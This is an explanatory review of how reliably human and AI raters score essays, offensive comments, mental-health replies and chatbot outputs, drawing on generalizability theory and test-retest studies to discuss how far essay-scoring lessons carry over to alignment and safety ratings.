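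Diederich and colleagues attribute more than half of the variability in grades to random error and individual raters' personal preferences, which they report together. To explain the rest, they used factor analysis, which uses the correlations between pairs of raters to find groups whose grades rise and fall together. They found a core of agreement about the papers' general merit, along with five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and "flavor". A rater who cares most about ideas would probably prefer a paper with original ideas and many spelling mistakes to a dull one with none, while a rater who cares most about mechanics would probably prefer the dull one.

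Raters' professions did not predict well who would agree with whom. Raters in each field, such as law, agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. This may be because the English teachers graded more consistently, since random error in either person's grades lowers the correlation between them. Davani and colleagues likewise found people with different moral values within every region.

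Factor analysis can also find groups that are not real. In a smaller study of 20 raters and 38 essays, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found considerable general agreement and three weak groups. They warned that the groups might be due to chance. Accidental groups are less likely with 300 papers.

### Topics and raters as sources of error

Diederich and colleagues wanted to tell papers apart, but an examination board usually wants to know how well a student writes in general. Its object of measurement is therefore the student, and the choice of topic becomes a source of error. G studies in this field call a topic or exercise a task. The person-by-task component shows how much the ranking of students changes from one task to another, and the person-by-rater component shows how much it changes from one rater to another.

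*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared these components in five tests of practical skill, including the Californian science test that Brennan later used as an example. In every test, the person-by-task component made up about half the variation or more, while the rater components were zero or negligible.

| Test | People tested | Person-by-task share of variation | G with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for a G of about 0.80 |
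|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science experiments | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Californian school science | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists' work | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen's work | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The components given earlier imply that, in the Californian test, even an unlimited number of raters for a single task would raise G only from 0.32 to 0.38.

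Some of this apparent task effect may come from the day of the test. Students normally do each task once, so a poor result in an experiment with paper towels could mean that the student finds such experiments hard or that something went wrong that day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* addresses this objection to the 1993 results. Shavelson and colleagues already had some evidence from 26 students who did two science tasks in May and again in October. Lasting differences in which task suited which student made up 32% of the variation, but 59% came from students doing relatively better on one task in May and on the other in October. These shares are rough because there were so few students and tasks. Raters again added almost no variation.

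Raters matter more in tests of writing, though usually still less than tasks. *Task and rater effects in L2 speaking and writing* (In'nami and Koizumi, 2016) combined 22 datasets on second-language writing. Tasks and their interactions explained more of the variation in scores than raters and their interactions. For both, the interactions outweighed the independent effects, so a task's overall difficulty mattered less than how well it suited particular students, and a rater's overall harshness mattered less than which students the rater favoured.

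Most of the variation in those 22 datasets came from the students' performance, but other writing studies found a smaller share. In *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015) collected 12 texts in four genres from each student. Only 10% of the variance in scores reflected individual writing skill that held across raters, tasks and genres. The mix of genres may explain part of the difference. Second-language learners may also differ more from one another, because a weak command of the language affects everything a person writes.

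*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, a study of an American test for admission to graduate school, found a correlation of 0.70 between two raters' scores for the same essay from ordinary coursework. The average of a student's scores on two assignments had a reliability of only 0.54, which implies a correlation of about 0.37 between the two scores. Nobody had designed the assignments to be equivalent, so some of the gap between the two correlations is to be expected.

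Research on essay scoring counts against double marking, in which two people score the same essay. Lee and Kantor, in *Dependability of New ESL Writing Test Scores*, studied new tasks for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Brown (2011), in *What do the L2 Generalizability Studies Tell Us?*, reports that their data came from 488 people who each did six tasks, with two ratings per essay. Adding tasks improved reliability more efficiently than adding ratings of each essay. Similarly, two essays with one rater each produce a more reliable score than one essay with two raters, according to *Using Generalizability Theory in Test Design* (2004), a newsletter from ETS, which publishes TOEFL.

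Lee and Kantor also found that single ratings were more reliable when a different person rated each of a student's essays. This is probably because a rater who dislikes a student's style can then affect only one of that student's scores.

### Human and AI raters of Chinese writing

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a full set of variance components for both human raters and language models. This small study used tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which American students can use to earn college credit. Thirty college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on sets of pictures and answered two emails. Two experienced exam raters scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6, and so did seven AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Song and colleagues gave the models the scoring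 rubric and sample texts for several score levels.

The table shows each component as a share of the variation in single scores.

| Source of variation | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: some students write better overall | 42% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| Task: some topics get lower scores | 13% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Rater: some raters are harsher | 13% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
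| Person by task: students do well on different topics | 14% | 26% | 13% | 31% |
| Person by rater: raters favour different students | 9% | 5% | 9% | 2% |
| Task by rater: raters are harsher on different topics | 0% | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Residual | 10% | 8% | 30% | 29% |

Among the human raters, the ranking of students varied more with the topic than with the rater, slightly more for stories and much more for emails. The AI models differed less from one another in severity than the two humans did, but they agreed less about which students wrote better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, G was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI models. Thirty students and two human raters are too few for precise estimates, especially of severity. The AI models, which included ChatGPT-3.5, are also old, and newer ones may well agree more.

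As in the Californian science test, an ordinary agreement figure would have hidden the effect of the topic. The two human raters' scores correlated at about 0.850 on any one email task, but the coefficient for generalizing from one rater and one email to other raters and other emails was 0.535. The corresponding figures for the AI models were 0.651 and 0.289.

The variance components can also be used to compare adding raters with adding tasks. If one human rater scores one story and one email from each student, G is 0.66. Adding a second rater raises G to 0.72, while adding a second story and email instead raises it to 0.76. Both options require four readings per student. Extra tasks have a smaller advantage here than in the science tests, partly because a rater's liking for a student's style affects the scores of all that student's texts.

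Panels of one human and two AI models were more reliable than panels of three AI models. But on emails, adding a second AI model to a panel of one human and one AI model unexpectedly made the scores less reliable. The simple average then gave two thirds of the weight to the AI models, which were less consistent than the human raters.

### What rubrics and training change

Trained raters with a rubric usually agree much better than Diederich's raters did. In *Where Student Teachers Struggle*, two trained raters scored short argumentative essays on four criteria. The reliability of their average score ranged from 0.76 for audience awareness to 0.87 for organisation, which implies roughly 0.61 to 0.77 for a single rater.

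Lay raters can disagree far more. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* reports how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored answers to creativity tests. Differences between raters accounted for 27% of the variance in scores for unusual uses of an object, and 57% for possible consequences of an imagined event.

These studies used different texts and different people, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) tested an aid to raters more directly by having them judge each new text against a scale of benchmark texts. Compared with other ways of scoring, using benchmarks was associated with less variance between raters and less task-specific variance. Raters could also use the same benchmarks for several topics without losing reliability, at least within a genre.

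Rubrics help raters agree partly by replacing judgements with observations. The examiners of the Marine Corps riflemen marked each step of a task, such as installing a field telephone, as right or wrong. Under the AP Chinese rubric, a story must cover all four pictures to earn the top score of 6, however much the rater likes it.

Agreement can also depend on who the raters are. Shavelson and colleagues defined the universe of raters as all the people who could be trained to rate reliably. The negligible rater components they found therefore describe agreement among such people, and a random sample of parents or teachers might disagree much more.

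Training does not always work either. In Hardy's study of mathematics lessons, G for a single rating stayed low even among certified raters. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* notes that individual raters struggle to stay consistent even with a carefully constructed rubric.

Scoring criteria separately can make the choice of topic matter more. When human raters scored stories in Song and colleagues' study, the person-by-task component was 0.093 for a single overall score and 0.286 for a separate score on how fully students completed the task. In'nami and Koizumi found a similar pattern in speaking tests, where scoring criteria separately was associated with larger person-by-task interactions.

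### How far the comparison with alignment ratings holds

When a developer compares AI models, prompts are equivalent to essay topics, so a test with only a few prompts will probably give an unreliable ranking even if the raters agree closely.

Disagreement between raters is the main problem for a moderation team that judges single replies, as it was for Diederich and colleagues. If the team's raters agreed only as well as Diederich's, the usual three to five raters per reply would give a G between 0.57 and 0.69.

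The comparison is weaker when it comes to training. An examination board can decide how much spelling counts, because its score is supposed to measure performance under its own rubric. Suppose an evaluator trained the thirteen people who rated the comment about the Catholic Church until they all gave it the same rating. The evaluator would no longer know how many of them had found the comment offensive. If the evaluation was supposed to detect differences in what people across cultures accept, the training would have removed those differences from the ratings.

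Diederich's raters also differed in what they valued. No fact about an essay settles whether original ideas should outweigh bad spelling, yet later raters with rubrics have scored essays consistently. People with different values can evidently apply the same rule if someone has the authority to set it. An AI developer has that authority over whether a reply breaks its own policy, for instance by promoting a brand, and it can train raters to judge this as an examination board does. It does not have the same authority over whether readers find a joke about religion acceptable.

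The reply also depends on the assumption that disagreement over values is no deeper than disagreement over essays. Diederich's raters agreed to a substantial degree about which papers were good, and a rater who thinks spelling is unimportant can deduct marks for misspellings without much discomfort. Someone who considers an AI's response blasphemous may be less willing to follow a rubric that requires marking it as harmless.

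Essay research provides little evidence on whether such disagreements follow cultural lines. Brown gathered 44 G studies of second-language tests for his synthesis. He left out the only study he found that focused on native and non-native speakers as raters, because a single study could not show a pattern.

Some specialists in writing assessment object to standardising raters even for essays. Haswell describes critics, among them Bob Broad, who see the 1961 study as an attempt to simplify and standardise the evaluation of writing. Haswell thinks the scoring scale that Diederich later developed from the five factors was meant instead to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences.

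Alignment evaluators could also use criteria this way. Two raters who disagree about whether a reply is acceptable might both say that it is accurate and insulting. Their answers on each criterion would show that they understood the reply the same way and disagreed only about whether the insult matters.

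## Differences between raters and between items

Two raters may disagree because one is more severe, or because they rank the replies differently, which is a rater-by-item interaction. Some replies score worse than others whoever rates them, and more ambiguous replies get a wider spread of scores.

In the invented scores below, three raters judge how acceptable three chatbot replies are, from 1 to 5, where 5 is fully acceptable.

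| Reply | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Joke about religion | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Blunt advice about weight | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Rater B is two points harsher than rater A on every reply. They never give the same score, but they agree completely about which replies are better. Raters A and C are equally severe, both averaging 4, but they rank the replies in opposite orders. Someone who only counted matching scores would conclude that A agrees more with C than with B, because A and C both give the joke a 4.

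A and B also share an item effect, since both rated the medical answer two points above the advice about weight. Averaging their scores gives 4, 3 and 2, which preserves the effect. Averaging A's and C's scores gives 4, 4 and 4, which hides that each of them found one reply much worse than another.

When every rater has scored the same replies and the aim is to rank them, averaging over raters only has to reduce the interaction between rater and reply, because differences in severity cancel out. For a pass or fail verdict, averaging has to reduce both. With a pass mark of 3.5, for example, rater A would pass two of the replies and rater B none. Averaging only brings severity closer to the average of the rater pool, so a larger panel from a strict pool is still strict. Averaging over more raters does not reduce item effects.

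### How much each source contributes

Differences in raters' severity account for much of the variation in ratings of offensive language. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) attributed 39.5% of the variance in the D3CODE ratings to individual raters and less than 4% to their countries and regions. The ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 points on the five-point scale, so severity alone would have a standard deviation of about 0.8. Averaging five raters per comment would reduce the error from severity to a little under 0.4 of a point, which is still enough to change the verdict on a comment near the threshold.

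In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States score the same 150 requests to an AI model for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Features of the requests, such as the kind of harm and the values at stake, explained 27% of the variation in scores. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. These figures probably understate how much of the variation comes from requests and from raters, because no list of features captures everything about either. The difference between 2.3% here and 39.5% in D3CODE suggests that questionnaires miss most of what makes one rater harsher than another, although the two studies used different material and raters.

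Ambiguity was greatest for requests of intermediate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because ratings cannot spread far around an average close to 0 or 100. Averaging over 100 people gives a precise mean for an ambiguous request, but some people will still find it harmless and others alarming.

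Raters' individual patterns carry over from one item to the next. Li, Mire and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 predict scores for 50 requests from scores for 100 others. Its average error was about 25 points when it was given the group's average scores and about 20 points when it was given one person's own scores. Some of that improvement may come from learning how harshly the person scores overall, so it does not show how much of the interaction between rater and item is stable.

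Such patterns are hard to see in a single rating. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. A classifier correctly identified which of the four had given an answer 57% of the time from one answer and 96% of the time from 50 answers averaged together, compared with 25% by chance. Writing habits such as the length of the explanations helped the classifier, so the people's judgements alone would be less distinctive. The task also did not involve safety, where patterns could be stronger or weaker.

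### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Trained specialists can disagree as much as crowdworkers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. After 90 minutes of training on the rubric, each psychiatrist scored every reply on eight criteria, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

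The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each criterion and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Criterion | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
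| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Under a common guideline, reliability below 0.40 is poor, and no criterion reached 0.40 with a single rater. Even when all three psychiatrists' ratings were averaged, reliability was below 0.40 for boundaries and the likelihood of harm.

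The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies where a mistake could be most dangerous. Their scores for replies to messages about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 of a point away from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 for messages about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). This difference is statistically significant but modest (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26). Disagreement was also high for hallucinations (0.60) and self-harm (0.57). It also depended on which AI model had written the reply. On boundaries, disagreement was 0.92 of a point for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.2, so a reliability figure from one model's replies may not hold for another's.

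Jafari and colleagues, who interviewed the psychiatrists after the rating, argue that they disagreed because they used different clinical frameworks, not because they were careless. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, B cared whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. On boundaries, C gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

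Carelessness is a poor explanation for the scores on boundaries. Random slips tend to cancel out over 360 replies, so they would not leave C's average 1.69 points below A's. C gave 332 of the replies a 2, which could mean that C had stopped reading, but it also fits the rule C described in the interview, since the rubric's description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer".

Most of the disagreement on boundaries came from differences in raters' severity. Jafari and colleagues do not report variance components, but their averages and coefficients imply that severity made up about two thirds of the variance. Without these differences, the ICC for one rater would have been roughly 0.2 to 0.3 instead of 0.087. The higher figure is still poor, but it is the relevant one for ranking.

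Severity also explains why Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative, at −0.203. Alpha falls when some raters score more harshly than others. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had ranked any reply above another. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

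The rubric may have caused much of the gap. A score of 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. No score fits a reply that recommends professional care but never says it comes from an AI, so each psychiatrist had to decide which part of the definition counted. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately would probably have produced much closer agreement.

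Jafari and colleagues doubt that further calibration would help, because it might push experts to conform or make one of them abandon a defensible philosophy. That is a fair objection to making experts agree on whether a disclaimer is essential. It is a weaker objection to asking them whether a reply contains a disclaimer, because that is a matter of fact.

The harm scores fit the explanation badly. C gave the highest scores of the three for both severity and likelihood of harm, and Jafari and colleagues read this as C seeing the most harm. But a 5 on their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the replies the least harmful. If C instead misread the scale's direction, the scores would be measurement error, which the researchers reject as an explanation.

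Because only one psychiatrist represented each framework, the framework's effect on the ratings can't be separated from that person's habits. A better test would be to recruit several psychiatrists for each framework and check whether those who share a framework agree more with one another than with the rest. The interviews also came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found principles to justify scores they had given by instinct. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so some of the disagreement may still be due to slips.

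### What predicts a rater's scores

If raters have stable standards, the usual way to try to predict them is from demographics, which are easier to collect than hundreds of ratings. But differences in severity between individual raters can make demographics look more useful than they are. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) found that Black raters gave online comments higher offensiveness scores than other raters did, and that people over 60 gave higher scores than middle-aged people. The paper's statistical model allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters. Each rater scored about 50 comments, and the model treated those scores almost as if each came from a different person. With such a model, a few severe raters in a small group can look like a difference between groups.

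When Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *Who and What?* with a separate severity estimate for each rater, no demographic trait still had a clear effect by itself. They also analysed D3CODE, Stanford Toxicity and a hate-speech collection. They tested up to 5,264 possible influences at a time, including properties of the text, traits of the rater and combinations of the two. Their method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect missing from their results may still exist.

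In Pei and Jurgens's data and the hate-speech collection, most of the clear effects came from properties of the text, such as the number of hateful words. Raters' traits mattered only in combination with these properties. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Because of this rater-by-item interaction, a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old could rank a comment full of slurs and a politely worded insult differently.

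Such combinations are weak predictors of how new raters will behave. Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE raters into two similar halves who had scored the same comments, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. For example, abusive words had a distinct effect on raters from Egypt in one half but not in the other. In the hate-speech collection, Hindu raters seemed to judge texts with slang and misspellings less harshly, but the researchers suspect this happened because of which texts those raters chanced to receive.

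Two attitudes predicted ratings in all three samples that Maurer and colleagues drew from Stanford Toxicity: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. This is not surprising, because both are almost second ratings of the same comment.

Moral values explain differences between raters somewhat better than demographics do. In both halves of D3CODE, the only trait with a clear effect by itself was Care, the importance a person attaches to protecting others from harm. Davani and colleagues had already found that raters who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 of a point higher. The estimated effect of the country's average Care score was larger, at 0.27, but not statistically significant. With only 21 countries, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either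 no effect or a sizeable one.

A rater's demographic group is a poor proxy for their values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge YouTube comments, reports that raters' moral profiles varied widely within demographic groups. The clusters of raters with similar profiles were spread evenly across two generations.

Saakyan and colleagues accept that moral values and a rater's own past behaviour predict safety ratings better than broad demographics do, but they defend demographic groups as a cheaper proxy. The advantage of values is also modest, since a shift of 0.14 is small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.8 for severity. In Li, Mire and colleagues' data, the strongest predictors of higher harm scores were experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media, neither of which is a moral value.

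### How the instrument changes ratings

Scores also depend on the scale, the format of the task and the wording of the instructions. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The items included chatbot answers, toxic comments and moral decisions.

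| Scale | ICC, mean of 12 people | Implied ICC, one person | ICC between people's mean and AI models' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The scales look almost equally reliable when ratings are averaged over 12 people, but the implied reliability of a single rater differs more between them. The dip on the 0–10 scale came almost entirely from the six men, whose average ratings had an ICC of 0.836 on that scale and 0.904 and 0.898 on the other two. The six women's average ratings had an ICC of 0.932 on the 0–10 scale and 0.933 and 0.920 on the others. One or two men who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused the whole dip.

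The students could also give fractions on every scale, so the short scale was not really coarser than the long ones. This makes the experiment of little use for the usual choice between five boxes and a slider. It does show that a developer who validates an AI rater against people on one scale cannot assume the same agreement on another. The best scale also varied by task. For general chatbot answers, people and AI models agreed most on the 0–10 scale, with an ICC of 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100.

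Some evaluations ask raters to choose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, which should remove the effect of rater severity. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had graduate students judge 720 pairs of AI replies both ways, with the same two students judging a given pair both times. They scored each reply from 1 to 5, and separately chose the better reply and said how much better it was.

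Agreement was no higher when students chose between replies than when they scored each one singly. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for choices. When Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out each student's preference from the single scores, kappa for the preferred reply was 0.38, compared with 0.40 when the students chose directly. The students therefore differed about which reply was better, and differences in how severely they scored were probably not the main problem. The instructions made disagreement more likely by leaving "quality" undefined, so one student could reward helpfulness and another harmlessness.

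The ambiguous items also differed between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart. About 10% of single-score items and 13% of choice items met this definition. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give a little over 0.1. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But with only two raters per item, a slip by either student could make a clear item look ambiguous in one format and not the other.

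The wording of instructions has smaller effects. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave different groups of people in the United States different instructions for rating the offensiveness of the same comments. Ratings shifted significantly when the researchers did any of the following:

- reversed the order of the labels
- changed the strength or number of the labels
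- added definitions
- asked for a confidence score

Adding a conjunction, misspelling a label, using capital letters and asking people to be careful made no significant difference.

The statistically significant changes scored 0.32 to 0.35 on a measure of the distance between two sets of answers, where 0 means identical, and the other changes scored 0.29 to 0.31. Most of that distance probably reflects chance differences between the groups, since only ten people rated each comment under each version. The significance test also treated all answers as independent, although each person gave about 20 of them. As in Pei and Jurgens's analysis, a few severe raters in one group could make the instructions seem to matter.

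Giving raters a definition does not remove disagreement between regions either. Davani and colleagues found slightly smaller differences between regions among the D3CODE raters who received one, but the differences remained significant.

Changing what raters judge may improve agreement more than rewording the instructions. In *That is Unacceptable*, raters agreed more about the stance a comment expressed than about whether the comment was unacceptable.

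## Whether the same rater gives the same verdict twice

A rater who calls a chatbot's joke unsafe one week may call it safe the next. Researchers cannot tell such changes from disagreement between raters unless raters judge the same items again later.

Suppose two raters hold the same view of the joke, and each would call it unsafe 80% of the time. If one rater judged it twice, both answers would be "unsafe" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both "safe" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the answers would match 68% of the time. The same calculation applies to one answer from each rater, so the two raters would disagree about a third of the time even though they hold the same view.

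If their views do differ, the disagreement grows:

disagreement between two raters = their average disagreement with themselves + (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two raters' chances of answering "unsafe". If the second rater would say "unsafe" on only 20% of occasions, the two disagree 0.32 + 0.36 = 68% of the time. So, on average, raters cannot agree with one another more than they agree with themselves. The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, which is false if the rater remembers the first one.

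### Retests of labels and preferences

In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had crowdworkers in the United States label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. For each of four tasks, the researchers picked 50 texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed both rounds of every task. The last column of the table shows the rate at which raters contradicted themselves divided by the rate at which they contradicted one another. By the formula above, this ratio is the share of the disagreement between raters that inconsistency alone would produce.

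| Task | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier answer | Share due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four tasks | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

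Raters changed about a quarter of their answers, and lasting differences of opinion about offensiveness added only six percentage points to the disagreement. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of their answers, so a few careless people did not cause this. In an earlier study of hate speech over a similar interval, raters repeated 74.5% of their answers on average, which is almost the same. But 16 people is a small sample, and the proportions could be quite different for ordinary texts.

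These results don't mean that the differences in severity in D3CODE were just slips, because random slips mostly cancel over the 40 or so comments each rater scored. A rater's mood that day is harder to rule out, because it could affect all of their scores and look like lasting severity.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped retests would show why people disagree about a text. They reasoned that a text probably divides opinion if raters contradict one another but repeat their own answers, and is probably ambiguous if raters also contradict themselves. To test this, two researchers labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The labels did not match the consistency figures, and the two researchers barely agreed with each other on some tasks, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. The experiment therefore does not support the idea, though it may still be right.

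Researchers rarely measure whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 56, out of more than 80,000, that did, though many of the others had no need to. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough detail to work out the interval between ratings, and most of the rest had raters repeat items within a single session.

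Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite the same count and add interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Very few had measured test-retest reliability. One asked whether it meant checking over your own work, and added, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Two others thought it especially valuable, one because a rater's understanding of a concept changes as they work through the data.

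Retests of people's preferences between AI answers are even harder to find. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten people compare the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from under 60% to almost 80%. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

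### Whether feedback records stable preferences

Developers also use human ratings to train AI models, rewarding the kinds of reply that people prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these ratings do not record a genuine preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They sort answers into four types and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater gave the same reply from the same AI model scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale.

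| Type | What the rater is doing | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having an opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the reply or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
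| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, though not yet a settled one | 1 | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they show that large swings happen, but not how often. The counts also depend heavily on how the researchers classified the cases. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so inconsistent scores for greetings were almost bound to count as non-attitudes. Some of those scores may have differed simply because PRISM's raters began each conversation by scoring several AI models' replies to the same prompt. A greeting might get 100 next to poor replies and 10 next to better ones.

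Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of pairs of similar prompts. This figure is a poor measure of instability, because similar prompts did not always get the same reply, and a rater who gives a good reply 90 and a bad one 40 is not being inconsistent. Among the 136 inconsistent pairs they examined more closely, only 65 had identical replies.

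The second dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used is PluriHarms, the harmfulness scores from Li, Mire and colleagues. No rater scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores for requests that meant roughly the same thing. Across three such pairs, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about manipulating boron levels. But the average scores for those two requests also differed by 15 points, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference. The second request mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering.

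For the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random

A theme is a kind of harm, such as self-harm or loss of privacy, and the rater must have scored at least five requests on it. A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores within the theme are no more alike than a random selection of their scores. Most raters averaged below 1, so they were more consistent than chance. The ratios varied widely, but there was no separate cluster of bad raters, and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratios. The estimated variances imply that about half of the variation in the ratios came from the themes and only about a tenth from lasting differences between raters.

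The less consistent half of the raters were more permissive, giving harm scores 13 points lower on average, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise. They report that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but their appendix counts 17 such requests, which would be 11% of the 150 in PluriHarms.

The ratio is a seriously flawed measure of instability because requests on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives a mild question about privacy 10 and a request for help with stalking 90, while another gives both 90. The first rater has the higher variance within the theme but may just be distinguishing between the two requests. If many of the "inconsistent" raters are like this, removing them would make the panel harsher without making it more reliable. That could explain both the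 13-point gap and the changed verdicts. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same requests again.

### Consistency on easy and difficult questions

People can be extremely consistent when a question is easy. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

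The lower figures are closer to those of Abercrombie and colleagues than they look. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will match 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The match rate was 74% for texts chosen because people disagreed about them. Evaluators can probably trust a single rater's answer much more on an obviously harmful reply than on a borderline one.

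A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern among 404 people who had made the same kind of choice between patients in at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

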